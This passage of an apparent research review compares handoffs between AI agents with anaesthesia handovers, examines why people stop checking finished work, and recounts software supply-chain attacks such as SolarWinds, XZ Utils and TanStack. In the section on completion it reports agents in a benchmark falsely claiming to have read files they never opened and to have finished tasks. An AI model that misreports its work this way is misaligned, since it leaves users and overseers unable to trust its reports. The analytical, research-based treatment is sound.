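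A smaller experiment by Anchan and Sen complicates the case against handoffs in a different way. They gave the same small model arithmetic problems, with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and the problem. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 5.5% with no extra text to 6.0% with the most. But the instructions also told the model to end with a line in a set format. The model always included this line when there was no extra text, but omitted it in 51 responses (25.5%) when there was the most. In 47 of those 51, the answer was still right.

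An instruction can therefore lose its effect in a long context even when nobody has summarised it or passed it on. Keeping the whole vendor task with one agent would prevent the planner from rewording the approval requirement, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent still followed it 60,000 tokens later. A handoff that repeats the requirement next to the instruction to act could be safer than no handoff.

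### Whether a new worker catches old mistakes

So far, the only benefit of a fresh start we have considered is a shorter context. A new agent might also catch errors in the work it receives, and we can calculate from the ledger figures how good it would have to be at this to justify the handoff on that basis alone.

An agent that handles five transactions from a summary fails on at least one of them about 7% of the time. If the next agent could check those five transactions, never spoiled correct work, and redid faulty work as reliably as a first attempt, it would need to catch about 29% of the failures to make up for a 2% loss from the handoff. With a handoff after every transaction, even catching every failure would not be enough, because each agent fails only about 1% of the time and each handoff loses 2%.

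The two strongest models in Liu's experiments fell short of that, correcting at most a fifth of the misstated rules they received. But they had little to check the rules against, and the tasks are too different to compare directly.

Access to the source seems to matter more than using a new agent. In a further experiment by Ao and colleagues, a planning agent assigned resources to appointments using brief reports about what was available. It got five of eight cases right. A new agent that reviewed the plans using the same reports also got five right. Another new agent could look up the complete records, and it got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case. The planner had already made the best decisions the reports allowed, so rereading them couldn't have helped. Eight cases is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect from the proofs.

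When an agent hasn't made the best use of its information, a different approach can sometimes get the right answer. Tran and Kiela compared a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent with a chain of agents on 1,175 questions, using a budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens. The chain correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but missed 124 that the single agent got right.

Where only the chain succeeded, it had usually considered more possibilities. The right answer came up in its reasoning in 42% of those cases, compared with 13% for the single agent. The chain had often drifted from the question in the 124 cases where only the single agent succeeded, and in 23 of them the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final response. Splitting the work therefore brought the benefit its supporters expect, but it lost more correct answers than it gained.

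Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may catch more mistakes than an agent checking its own work, because it is less likely to repeat the reasoning that caused them. They call this plausible but untested. Testing it would require running the same checker on the same work, once inside the original agent's context and once outside it.

### Handovers during surgery

Hospitals have studied a similar trade-off for much longer. An anaesthetist may be tired after many hours of work, but a replacement has to learn about the patient in the middle of an operation.

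Sun, Jones and colleagues examined the records of 102,156 adults who had heart surgery in Ontario between 2008 and 2019 (*Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, 2022). In 1,926 of these operations (1.9%), one anaesthetist handed over to another and didn't return. Of the patients with a handover, 10.4% died within a year, compared with 4.8% of the others.

The two groups were very different to begin with. Among patients with a handover, 63% had operations lasting at least five hours, compared with 33% of the others. Handover patients were also nearly three times as likely to have emergency operations (14.8% against 5.2%) and more likely to need surgery on the thoracic aorta, the chest section of the body's main artery (19.2% against 7.6%).

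To make the groups comparable, the researchers gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone with their characteristics. For example, a patient who had a handover during a short, planned operation stood in for many similar patients who had none. After this adjustment, the hazard ratio for death within a year was 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.12), meaning that patients with a handover died at a rate about 66% higher. The ratio for death within 30 days was 1.89.

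HandiCAP, a German trial (Meersch and colleagues, 2022), tested anesthesia handovers during surgery by random assignment. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that the trial included 1,772 patients who had major surgery, 891 of them in the handover group. The main outcome was death, readmission to hospital or a serious complication within 30 days. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.10, which is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

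Zou and colleagues combined the HandiCAP trial with 13 observational studies in a meta-analysis of over a million patients. Handovers were associated with a 44% higher risk of death or complications in hospital and a 49% higher risk of death alone. These figures don't override the trial's result, because HandiCAP contributed fewer than 0.2% of the patients, and if the observational studies share a bias, combining them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

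Zou and colleagues also attributed 97.6% of the variation in the combined outcome to real differences between studies rather than chance. Their quality assessment does little to explain these differences, since it gave all 13 observational studies the same score. Their table also lists the Ontario study as single-centre, although it covered the whole province.

### How a harmless handover can look dangerous

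Confounding occurs when something else affects both who has a handover and who dies. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose handovers do no harm. Of 10,000 operations, 9,000 are short, with a 4% death rate, and 1,000 are long, with a 12% death rate. Handovers happen in 5% of the short operations and 50% of the long ones.

| | Operations | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
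| Handover | 450 short, 500 long | 18 + 60 = 78 | 8.2% |
| No handover | 8,550 short, 500 long | 342 + 60 = 402 | 4.4% |

Patients with a handover die almost twice as often as patients without one, but only because more of them had long operations. Comparing operations of similar length would remove the difference, and so would random assignment, which would spread long operations evenly between the groups.

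Liu, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, studied 700 older patients at two hospitals in Beijing, where anaesthetists handed over at the afternoon shift change. Operations still under way by then were likely to be long. Median operation time was 312 minutes and median blood loss 400 ml with a handover, compared with 189 minutes and 100 ml without. After adjustment, the odds of delirium were 1.79 times as high with a handover, but the confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 3.16. The adjustment didn't include operation length or blood loss, because neither was clearly linked to delirium in these patients.

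Sun, Jones and colleagues adjusted for the length of the operation, so a simple difference in length can't explain their result. But a six-hour operation may be complicated and go to plan, or it may run late because the patient keeps bleeding. If troubled operations more often run into a shift change, some of the deaths that follow a handover will have causes that came before it, and the researchers could adjust for those causes only as far as the records captured them.

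The weighting can also magnify such hidden differences. The 1,926 patients with a handover were weighted to represent the whole cohort, so each counted for about 53 people on average. Those whose operations took under five hours counted for about 93 each. A handover during a short operation is unusual, and if an unrecorded problem caused it, that problem would strongly influence the result.

Other heart surgery studies in Zou and colleagues' table fit this explanation. In Ontario, where 1.9% of patients had a handover, the hazard ratio for death within 30 days was 1.89. In another Canadian study, 6.7% had a handover and the odds ratio for death in hospital was 1.43. In a US study of about 103,000 patients, 8.5% had a handover and the odds ratio for death in hospital or within 30 days was 1.16. A handover may be a sign that something was unusual about the operation if handovers are rare, but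 researchers can infer less about the patient from one where they are routine. But three studies can't establish this pattern, and hospitals that hand over more often may also be better at it.

Factors other than confounding could also explain the disagreement. HandiCAP wasn't a trial of heart surgery, where a lost detail may matter more. Its handovers were planned, so the outgoing anaesthetist could prepare. And 1,772 patients are too few to rule out an effect on deaths alone, since death is much rarer than the combined outcome. The trial makes a large general harm from planned handovers unlikely, but it leaves open whether an unplanned handover in a difficult heart operation increases the risk of death.

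Terekhov and colleagues, whose study is also in the table, looked at both permanent handovers and temporary breaks in about 141,000 operations at a US hospital. They found no clear association between permanent handovers and death or serious complications (odds ratio 0.975). Operations in which the anaesthetist took a break had slightly better outcomes than others (odds ratio 0.933, confidence interval 0.890 to 0.977). The anaesthetist may have come back more alert, or the colleague who stepped in may have noticed something. But anaesthetists may also be more likely to take breaks when an operation is going well, which would produce the same result even if the breaks had no benefit.

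### What carries over to agents

None of these ratios can be used as an estimate for agents. A relief anaesthetist can look at the patient and the monitors, and can often question the colleague who is leaving. HandiCAP is therefore most relevant to handoffs where the receiver can examine the work directly, such as one coding agent taking over another's files. It provides little evidence about an executor that has only the planner's message.

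The long contexts that made the ledger agent less accurate are roughly comparable to fatigue. The benefit of having someone new look at the work may carry over less well to agents, because two anaesthetists differ in training and experience, while a new agent built on the same model is likely to have the same blind spots. Using a different model might help, but neither the proofs nor the ledger test covers this.

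Confounding is just as much a problem for agents. An agent that runs into trouble works for longer and fills its context, so it has to summarise or delegate more often. Records of ordinary use would therefore show more failures in runs with many handoffs even if the handoffs were harmless. A company that compared its own runs this way could easily conclude that it should stop delegating, when the runs with more handoffs failed more often because their tasks were harder.

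Agent researchers can avoid this more easily than hospitals because they can run the same case with and without a handoff. Anchan and Sen did so with 100 ledgers separate from those in the main test. After twelve transactions, they gave the next five both to the original agent and to a new agent with a handoff note. The original agent completed all five without an error in 81% of cases, and the new agent did so in 90%. In that comparison, starting fresh helped more than losing information hurt, though the note was designed to include everything the next agent would need.

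## Whether people stop checking once a task looks finished

The employee in the vendor example is the last person who could notice that security never approved the summary. People can miss something at this point for at least four reasons, which are easy to confuse because they lead to the same result. The employee might forget to log the approval number, a step that comes after the file has gone out. The employee's attention might have faded after two hours of reading agents' reports. The employee might trust this report without opening the file because the last fifty were correct. Or the employee might correct a misspelled word and overlook the customer's name that should have been blacked out.

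Only the first of these depends by definition on the main task being finished. The other three could happen at any handoff where a person reads an agent's work.

### Forgetting the last step

A post-completion error is forgetting a last step that comes after the main goal of a task has been met. *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error* (Byrne and Bovair, 1997) uses the usual example of leaving a bank card in the machine after taking the cash. The customer knows the card has to come out, but once they have the cash they came for, the remaining step can drop out of working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once.

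If this account is right, people should forget the last step more often when they have more to remember. Byrne and Bovair tested this with a computer game in which players had to switch off a tracking device after destroying an enemy ship. Some players had to memorise letters at the same time. Players with a large working memory and no letters to remember forgot to switch off the device about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for players with a small working memory and letters to remember.

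Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*, tested whether interruptions have a similar effect. Participants running a simulated doughnut machine set five compartments in a fixed order, started the machine and dismissed a report of how many doughnuts it had made. They then had to clean the machine before turning to a second computer for the next order. In some rounds, the screen switched without warning to an arithmetic task for 75 seconds.

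In the first experiment, 31 participants had to clean the machine after every order. In the second, 34 participants had to clean it in only a third of the rounds, and they learned when from a message at the start of the round.

| Timing of the interruption | Cleaning forgotten, first experiment | Cleaning forgotten, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Just before cleaning | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Earlier in the round | 8.9% | 17.6% |
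| No interruption | 8.6% | 23.5% |

According to the researchers, this happens because each step in a familiar routine reminds people of the next. Dismissing the report normally reminds participants to clean, and an interruption at that moment disrupts that reminder. An earlier interruption does less harm because participants still have to dismiss the report afterwards, which reminds them to clean.

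However, interruptions disrupted the middle of the task just as badly. In the first experiment, participants chose the wrong compartment 22.6% of the time right after an interruption, compared with 0.6% when there had been none. In the second, the figures were 48.5% and 0.9%. The last step differed in that people often forgot it even when nothing interrupted them.

It wasn't the step they forgot most often, though. Participants had to press a selector button before setting each compartment, and in the first experiment they forgot the first of these buttons in 115 of 341 rounds, or 34%. They forgot to clean the machine in 56, or 16%. In the second experiment, the figures were 33% and 27%. Li, Blandford and colleagues suggest that people may have more competing goals to remember at the start of a task, but they did not test this. **The step people forgot most often came at the beginning of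 the task.**

After the report, the doughnut screen showed where to collect the next order, which made the current one look finished although cleaning remained. Li, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Further investigations into post-completion error*, call this a "false completion signal", and the beginning of a task has no equivalent. In an experiment with 21 participants, everyone who went wrong after an interruption just before cleaning skipped ahead to the next order. After earlier interruptions, some people repeated a step they had already done. Even a 15-second interruption just before cleaning was followed by a 40% error rate, compared with 20% in the other rounds, though that group had only ten people.

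Other studies that Li, Blandford and colleagues review also suggest that the cause is memory rather than carelessness. A visual cue just before the last step eliminated the error, while a cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect. Praise, criticism and retraining did no better than ordinary practice.

### Checklists at the end of surgery

Operating theatres provide a test outside the laboratory. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has three parts: sign-in before anaesthesia, time-out before the first cut, and sign-out before the patient or the surgeons leave the room. At sign-out, the team confirms that it has counted the instruments and sponges, labelled any specimens and discussed the patient's recovery. If people stop checking when the main work is over, sign-out should be the part they complete least reliably.

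Surgical teams at Auckland City Hospital largely stopped checking once an operation looked finished. *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011) reports that an observer watched 100 operations and saw sign-in in 99, time-out in 94, and sign-out, the final part of the checklist, in two. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, later watched 100 operations at each of two hospitals, one of which had taken part in the original trial of the checklist, and sign-out was again the least common part at both.

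Other studies found much smaller differences or none. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) uses records of 8,622 operations. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* (Bajracharya, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) draws on records of 267 children's operations in Nepal. *Insights Into the Assessment of WHO-Recommended Practices Based on Surgical Operations* (Hussain, Ambareen and colleagues, 2025) combines observation with records for 250 operations in Lahore.

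| Study | Method | Sign-in | Time-out | Sign-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogts and colleagues | Observation | 99% | 94% | 2% |
| Hannam and colleagues, trial hospital | Observation | 96% | 99% | 22% |
| Hannam and colleagues, second hospital | Observation | 31% | 48% | 9% |
| Fridrich and colleagues | Records | 93% | 94% | 86% |
| Bajracharya and colleagues | Records | 55% | 48% | 57% |
| Hussain and colleagues | Both | 80% | 68% | 88% |

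The rows don't all measure the same thing. The Swiss study counted a part as done if the team had completed at least one item, while the Nepalese study counted only complete parts. When Fridrich and colleagues counted only complete parts, sign-out fell to 71%, compared with 87% for sign-in. The Lahore figures are unreliable, since the study's results table gives 199 of 250 operations as 88% when the correct figure is 80%.

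Sign-out generally looks far worse under direct observation than in records, which can be badly wrong. Sibhatu, Taye and colleagues (2022), in *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, cite a study in which 86% of checklists were complete according to patients' charts, but 27% according to direct observation.

### What the cameras recorded

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with what the nurses had entered in the electronic records for the same operations. On video, a checklist item counted only if somebody said it aloud at the right time.

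| | Sign-in | Time-out | Sign-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part carried out, on video | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Part carried out, in records | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Items covered, on video | 40% | 47% | 57% |
| Items covered, in records | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Staff paying attention, on video | 86% | 77% | 66% |

The records listed a sign-out in 42 operations, but the cameras showed one in only 36. At least six records therefore described a check that the team had not carried out as required.

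The video doesn't show a collapse at the end, however. When teams did a sign-out, they covered a larger share of its items than of the other two parts. That 57% leaves out the nine operations with no sign-out. Counting those as zero lowers it to about 45%, which is close to the 47% for time-out and above the 40% for sign-in. On the same basis, the records overstated sign-out by about 47 percentage points and time-out by 48. **The records were about as misleading before the first cut as they were at the end.**

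Attention fell from one part to the next, but the researchers measured it at sign-in only when the team confirmed the patient's identity, whereas they measured it throughout the other two parts. This may have made sign-in look better. Timing also explains some of the missing items. Teams counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they finished closing the wound, so the count qualified in only 42% of sign-outs. An early count is still a weakness, because a sponge can go missing afterwards.

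The Auckland results may also have less to do with completion than they seem to. Vogts and colleagues point out that sign-in and time-out come before a definite event, while sign-out only has to happen some time before the surgeons leave. The nurses who ran the checklist were also busy with other duties at that point. In Basel, where observers saw sign-out in 22% of operations, it was usually missed because key team members were unavailable, according to Sibhatu and colleagues. *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland* (Cullati, Licker and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of Swiss doctors in which 45% said their team rarely or never did a sign-out, but only 49% said their checklist included one.

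The Auckland trial hospital later put the checklist on the wall and made a different profession responsible for each part. Sign-out rose from 22% of operations to 84%. These figures compare two periods, so something else may have contributed, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't help losing interest once the main work is done.

### Attention over a long task

Fading attention is a separate problem, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

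*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies found the same curve, at least in group averages, so attention tends to fall fastest near the start of a watch. If the employee reads agents' reports all afternoon, they may give the tenth report nearly as little attention as the last, whether or not the reports describe finished work.

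The decline may also occur partly because people become less willing to report what they notice. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss evidence that observers become more reluctant to say they have seen something, while their ability to see it stays much the same. A tired reviewer could notice an odd sentence about approval and decide it isn't worth raising. Motivating reviewers might reduce this reluctance more easily than it could improve poor perception.

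Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested motivation directly. Participants watched pictures that changed every 0.8 seconds, pressing a button for a city and doing nothing for a mountain. They began with $18. In one version, each press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, pressing for one marked mountain would cost the whole $18. The researchers told participants this mountain could appear at any time, but always showed it after ten minutes.

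Accuracy declined in the first version, as usual. It declined less when participants risked a single large loss, especially if they had already done the other version. One explanation is that small losses gradually reduce the amount still at stake, while a single large loss keeps the full $18 at stake until the end. Esterman and colleagues also describe a study in which people who had been working for two hours recovered much of their performance when offered an incentive, so their attention evidently hadn't run out.

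### Effort before and after the end

If attention depends on what is at stake, it could recover as a task nears its end. Psychologists call this an end spurt, and Bergum and Lehr described one in *End Spurt in Vigilance* (1963). The $18 experiment isn't a direct test, because its participants didn't know when the task would end. But an end spurt would be evidence against the simple idea that people check less and less as they approach completion.

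The opportunity-cost model, which both Hemmerich and Esterman discuss, offers one way to explain a rise in effort before the end and a fall after it. On this model, people keep working on a task while it seems worth more than whatever else they could be doing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that finishing a review is worth 60 points to the reviewer and that other work is worth 2 points a minute. With an hour left, the review earns

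60 / 60 = 1 point per minute

so the reviewer's mind wanders to other work. With ten minutes left, it earns

60 / 10 = 6 points per minute

and the reviewer concentrates. Once the reviewer has signed off, more checking earns nothing, although the work is exactly as likely to contain a fault as it was a minute earlier.

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) found this pattern among café customers in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*. Customers with a loyalty card bought coffee more often as they got closer to a free cup, then slowed down when they started a new card. Buying coffee is very different from reviewing work, but the study shows that effort can rise before a goal and drop after it.

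This distinction helps predict when checking is likely to be weak. An employee who must inspect the summary before closing the ticket still has a task to finish, but once the ticket is closed, they have nothing to gain from looking again.

### Missing the second fault

Radiologists sometimes find one abnormality in an image and miss another. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990), Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities. Radiologists were then worse at detecting the original abnormalities.

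Studies that timed readers of chest X-rays found that they generally kept searching after the first find. This is evidence against treating "satisfaction of search" as a completion effect, in which radiologists stop looking because the first find makes the job seem done, as the name implies. *From "Satisfaction of Search" to "Subsequent Search Misses"* (2021), by Adamo and colleagues, reviews two other explanations for why people miss later targets. The first find may lead people to look for more of the same kind, or remembering it may use up some of the attention they need for the next.

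These explanations suggest different mistakes in the vendor example. An employee who stopped after the misspelled word would never read the rest of the summary, while one who had started looking for spelling mistakes would read all of it but not notice the customer's name. More time would help the first employee but might not help the second.

An honest report could conceivably cause the same problem. If an agent lists three defects in a billing service, a developer may concentrate on those three and check the rest less carefully. The radiology results don't show whether such a list would help or hurt, so researchers would need to compare what developers find with and without one.

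### Trusting automation too much

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it.

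In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They missed many of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and far fewer when its reliability varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught most failures. The participants stopped checking in the middle of continuous work, with no task finished, because the system seemed dependable and they had other things to do.

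Checking less is not always a mistake, however. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds a fault if there is one, and a missed fault costs two hours. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of a fault, *p*, satisfies

*p* × 120 > 5

which means a probability above about 4.2%. If the check catches only half of the faults, the threshold doubles to 8.3%. In Advani's airline and retail conversations, about one in ten ended with a false claim of success, so it would pay to check every claim on these assumptions. For an agent that was wrong once in a hundred times, it wouldn't. Someone who never checks could therefore be complacent with one agent and sensible with another, and a low rate of checking can't distinguish the two.

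### How people review agents' work

The available figures on agents mostly show how often people approve the agents' work. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission to act. This could mean that users click without reading, or that they check carefully and nearly all the requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. Experienced users let the agent work without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Rather than simply growing complacent, they seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching the work and stepping in. Whether this catches more faults depends on what they notice, which neither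 figure measures.

Those approvals come during the work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined whether the resulting work was accepted, using 567 code changes made with Claude Code and submitted to public projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the changes, and 54.9% of those accepted went in without further modification. They rejected about one change in six, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

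Someone may have read a change carefully even if nobody modified it, and a maintainer can ask for a new variable name without reading the difficult part of the code. Project histories can show that a change was merged without a recorded review, but a developer may have read it on their own machine first. To measure how well people check, researchers would have to plant known faults in agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch, as Smyth and colleagues did when they tested the agents themselves.

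### Which effects depend on completion

Forgetting a last step is by definition an effect of completion, and the drop in effort after a reward is another. Vigilance declines with time on a task, and complacency depends on how reliable a system seems and what other work people have, so both can weaken a check in the middle of a pipeline. People miss a second fault after they have found a first. The surgical results are mixed. Sign-out often gets less attention than the earlier checks, but unclear timing and absent staff explain at least some of the difference.

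An agent's false claim that it has finished most resembles a post-completion error, such as leaving a bank card in the machine after taking the cash, because in both cases something remains undone when the task appears to be over. But the customer doesn't claim to have taken the card, while agents in OverclaimBench wrote that they had read files they had never opened. Reading those files was also part of the main task, whereas a post-completion error occurs after the main task is complete.

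The causes probably differ too. People forget the card because they have met the goal that kept it in mind, and a well-timed reminder is enough to prevent the mistake. The proprietary models in OverclaimBench could still read their instructions, so rewards for looking successful may explain their false reports better than forgetting does, though the evidence for that is still incomplete.

The Copenhagen records are a closer human parallel, since some of them listed checks that the cameras didn't show. But the causes may differ. A nurse who ticks the box for a sponge count may be recording a real count done too early, while an agent that opened only one of 240 proofs hadn't read the others earlier.

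A false "done" can also trigger the human effects. The word "sent" may direct the employee's attention to the next ticket, as the doughnut screen did by showing the next order. To test this, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same faulty file, telling one group that the work was finished and the other that it was a draft to continue. If both groups had the same time and the same agent, and the first group caught fewer faults, the difference would come from the appearance of completion rather than from tiredness or trust.

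## Where attackers entered software supply chains

Most of the failures described so far were accidents. Attackers choose where to strike, so their targets are a different kind of evidence about which parts of a pipeline are weak. Software supply chains have a long record of attacks. Like chains of agents, they pass work through many stages, and the people who install the result seldom inspect it.

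Attackers' choices also depend on cost. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that tricking a maintainer out of a password takes one day and works 5% of the time, while breaking into a company's build system takes 100 days and works 30% of the time. In 100 days, an attacker can expect either

100 × 0.05 = 5 stolen passwords

or 0.3 successful break-ins. A single break-in attempt is six times as likely to succeed, but stealing passwords produces about 17 times as many successes. The build system would still be the better target if each break-in were worth more than 17 passwords. Frequent attacks on one point therefore show that attacking it pays, which can be true even if other points have weaker defences.

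### From source code to installation

A developer writes a change to a program, and someone else may review it before it enters the repository that stores the source code. A build system turns the source into a package. The project publishes the package to a registry, such as npm for JavaScript, and people or other programs select and install it from there.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for protecting this path. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists nine points where something can go wrong, with a known example of each.

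| Point | Example |
|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, sold as anti-spyware, was itself malicious |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | A SushiSwap contractor added code that redirected cryptocurrency |
| C. Source code management | An attacker broke into the server holding PHP's source code |
| D. External build parameters | The Great Suspender's publisher built it from something other than the stated source |
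| E. Build process | Attackers altered SolarWinds' software during the build |
| F. Artifact publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious Codecov file |
| G. Distribution channel | A researcher ran copies of registries that could have served malicious packages |
| H. Package selection | An attacker uploaded a package with a name similar to Browserify |
| I. Usage | Users leave default passwords unchanged |

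Points D, F, G and H mostly concern what passes from one stage to the next, while A, B, C and E concern the people and systems that do or store the work. The map gives only one example for each point, so it shows where attacks can happen but not how often.

Packages also depend on other packages, and points A to H apply to each of those too. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages. That gives an attacker 79 × 8 = 632 more points to consider, although many of these packages share the same registry and build services.

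Installing a package can be a handoff or a completion point, and one malicious release can pass through both. Installation is a handoff when a developer builds the package into another program, and a completion point when a company accepts a finished update and depends on it.

### What people trusted in four attacks

In 2018, the original developer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, handed it over to a volunteer. The package then delivered code for stealing cryptocurrency through a small dependency. It had 1.5 million weekly downloads, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Users had come to trust the package under its original developer, and they kept installing updates after the handover. Nobody compared the malicious release with its source code, which had no corresponding change, according to SLSA.

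In an attack discovered in 2020, attackers entered the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and added a backdoor during each build. They didn't need any change of ownership to do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the source repository stayed clean, the company signed the update with its own certificate, and some 18,000 customers installed it. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds. But the company had trusted its build system to turn clean source into a matching program, and nobody verified that it did.

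In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems use. The attacker had spent about two years contributing to the project and earning its maintainer's trust, and had become a maintainer with the authority to make releases. The attacker's release files contained a build script that activated the backdoor and was missing from the public source. People who package software for Linux systems used those files, assuming they matched the source.

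*Closing the Chain* (2025) classifies the main entry point as people for XZ Utils and as build infrastructure for SolarWinds. That reasonably explains how the XZ attacker got in, but the backdoor also relied on nobody verifying the transfer from public source to release. Comparing the two would have exposed the extra script in the release, though not a backdoor that the same trusted maintainer had put entirely in the source.

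In March 2025, an attacker compromised tj-actions, a component that projects used in their automated builds and often requested by a version label such as "v1". The attacker moved the labels to code that took secrets from the build machines and wrote them into logs. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026) explains that anyone could read those logs on public projects. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) reports that more than 23,000 repositories used the component. A developer might have reviewed and approved the code behind a label months earlier, but that review did not cover the attacker's code.

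The security company CloudSEK traces the attack to another project, reviewdog, which automatically gave active contributors write access. The attacker contributed enough to qualify, then moved one of reviewdog's labels. Moving the labels in tj-actions required write access there too, so access controls had failed before anyone relied on the moved labels.

### Worms and a valid record of a compromised build

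Since 2025, attackers have also used worms that spread from package to package. A typical worm steals credentials from a computer that installs an infected package, then uses them to publish infected versions of other packages.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a case that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active session at a software company, and an AI coding assistant recommended a malicious package. After the company installed it, the attacker obtained credentials and released a worm that spread through roughly 100 internal repositories.

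An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, showed that a worm can also spread through a project's own release process. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The worm went on to reach more than 170 packages. Grafana Labs, a software company hit the same day, hired Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the production code delivered to Grafana's users.

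The TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where a package came from and how it was built. SLSA (2026) explains that an automated workflow ran an outsider's proposed code with the project's own privileges, and that code altered files in a store that several builds shared. When the real release build later reused those files, they took the temporary credential that identified the build to npm, and the attacker used it to publish the packages.

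The attestations correctly named the repository, the workflow and the branch. Anyone who checked that the packages came from TanStack's usual release process would have accepted them, because they did. **The provenance was accurate, but the build had already been compromised.**

SLSA defines levels of protection for builds. Level 2 requires a hosted service to produce authenticated provenance, as npm's system does. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing credentials out of their reach. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked this attack because the attacker needed both the shared store and the credential.

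This account is partly a defence of SLSA's own framework, but it also describes the framework's limits. SLSA doesn't cover whether a project has configured its workflows safely, and it can't show that the source does what the developers intended. On GitHub, reaching Level 3 currently requires a shared workflow, so a project has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

The project's test step detected a problem, and both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. But passing the tests wasn't a condition of release, and the attacker's code published the packages without waiting for the results. An alert for any package published during a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes.

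### What a change in provenance can reveal

A missing attestation might still be a useful warning. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this on 12 incidents in which attackers published with stolen credentials. In one, on March 31, 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package.

The test used an optional rule in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. The rule refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. It caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all in the five incidents where earlier releases had such evidence. The other seven incidents had no earlier evidence to compare against. Because the rule checks only whether evidence is present, attackers could have got 15 of those 17 releases past it by adding evidence,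 in most cases provenance from a repository of their own.

The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With the rule on, the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install. Fourteen of these failures came from one release, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the semver package.

A check that compares a release only with others in the same version series would accept that fix, but it would also accept one of the malicious axios releases, 0.30.4. The maintainers' 0.30.3 came from the same account, and neither release had provenance. A change in provenance shows that someone published a release differently, which can happen in an attack or when a maintainer is in a hurry.

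### Approvals that no longer fit

Trusted publishing lets a project authorize an automated workflow to publish its packages, so maintainers don't need to keep a password or long-lived token. In 2026, Bloom Security found that npm identified the workflow's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Someone who later acquired that name could also gain permission to publish the packages.

A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing, a feature meant to make stolen credentials less useful, made it possible to publish packages without stealing credentials. More than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million downloads between them, according to Adebayo (2026), *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on October 2, almost four months after Bloom's report.

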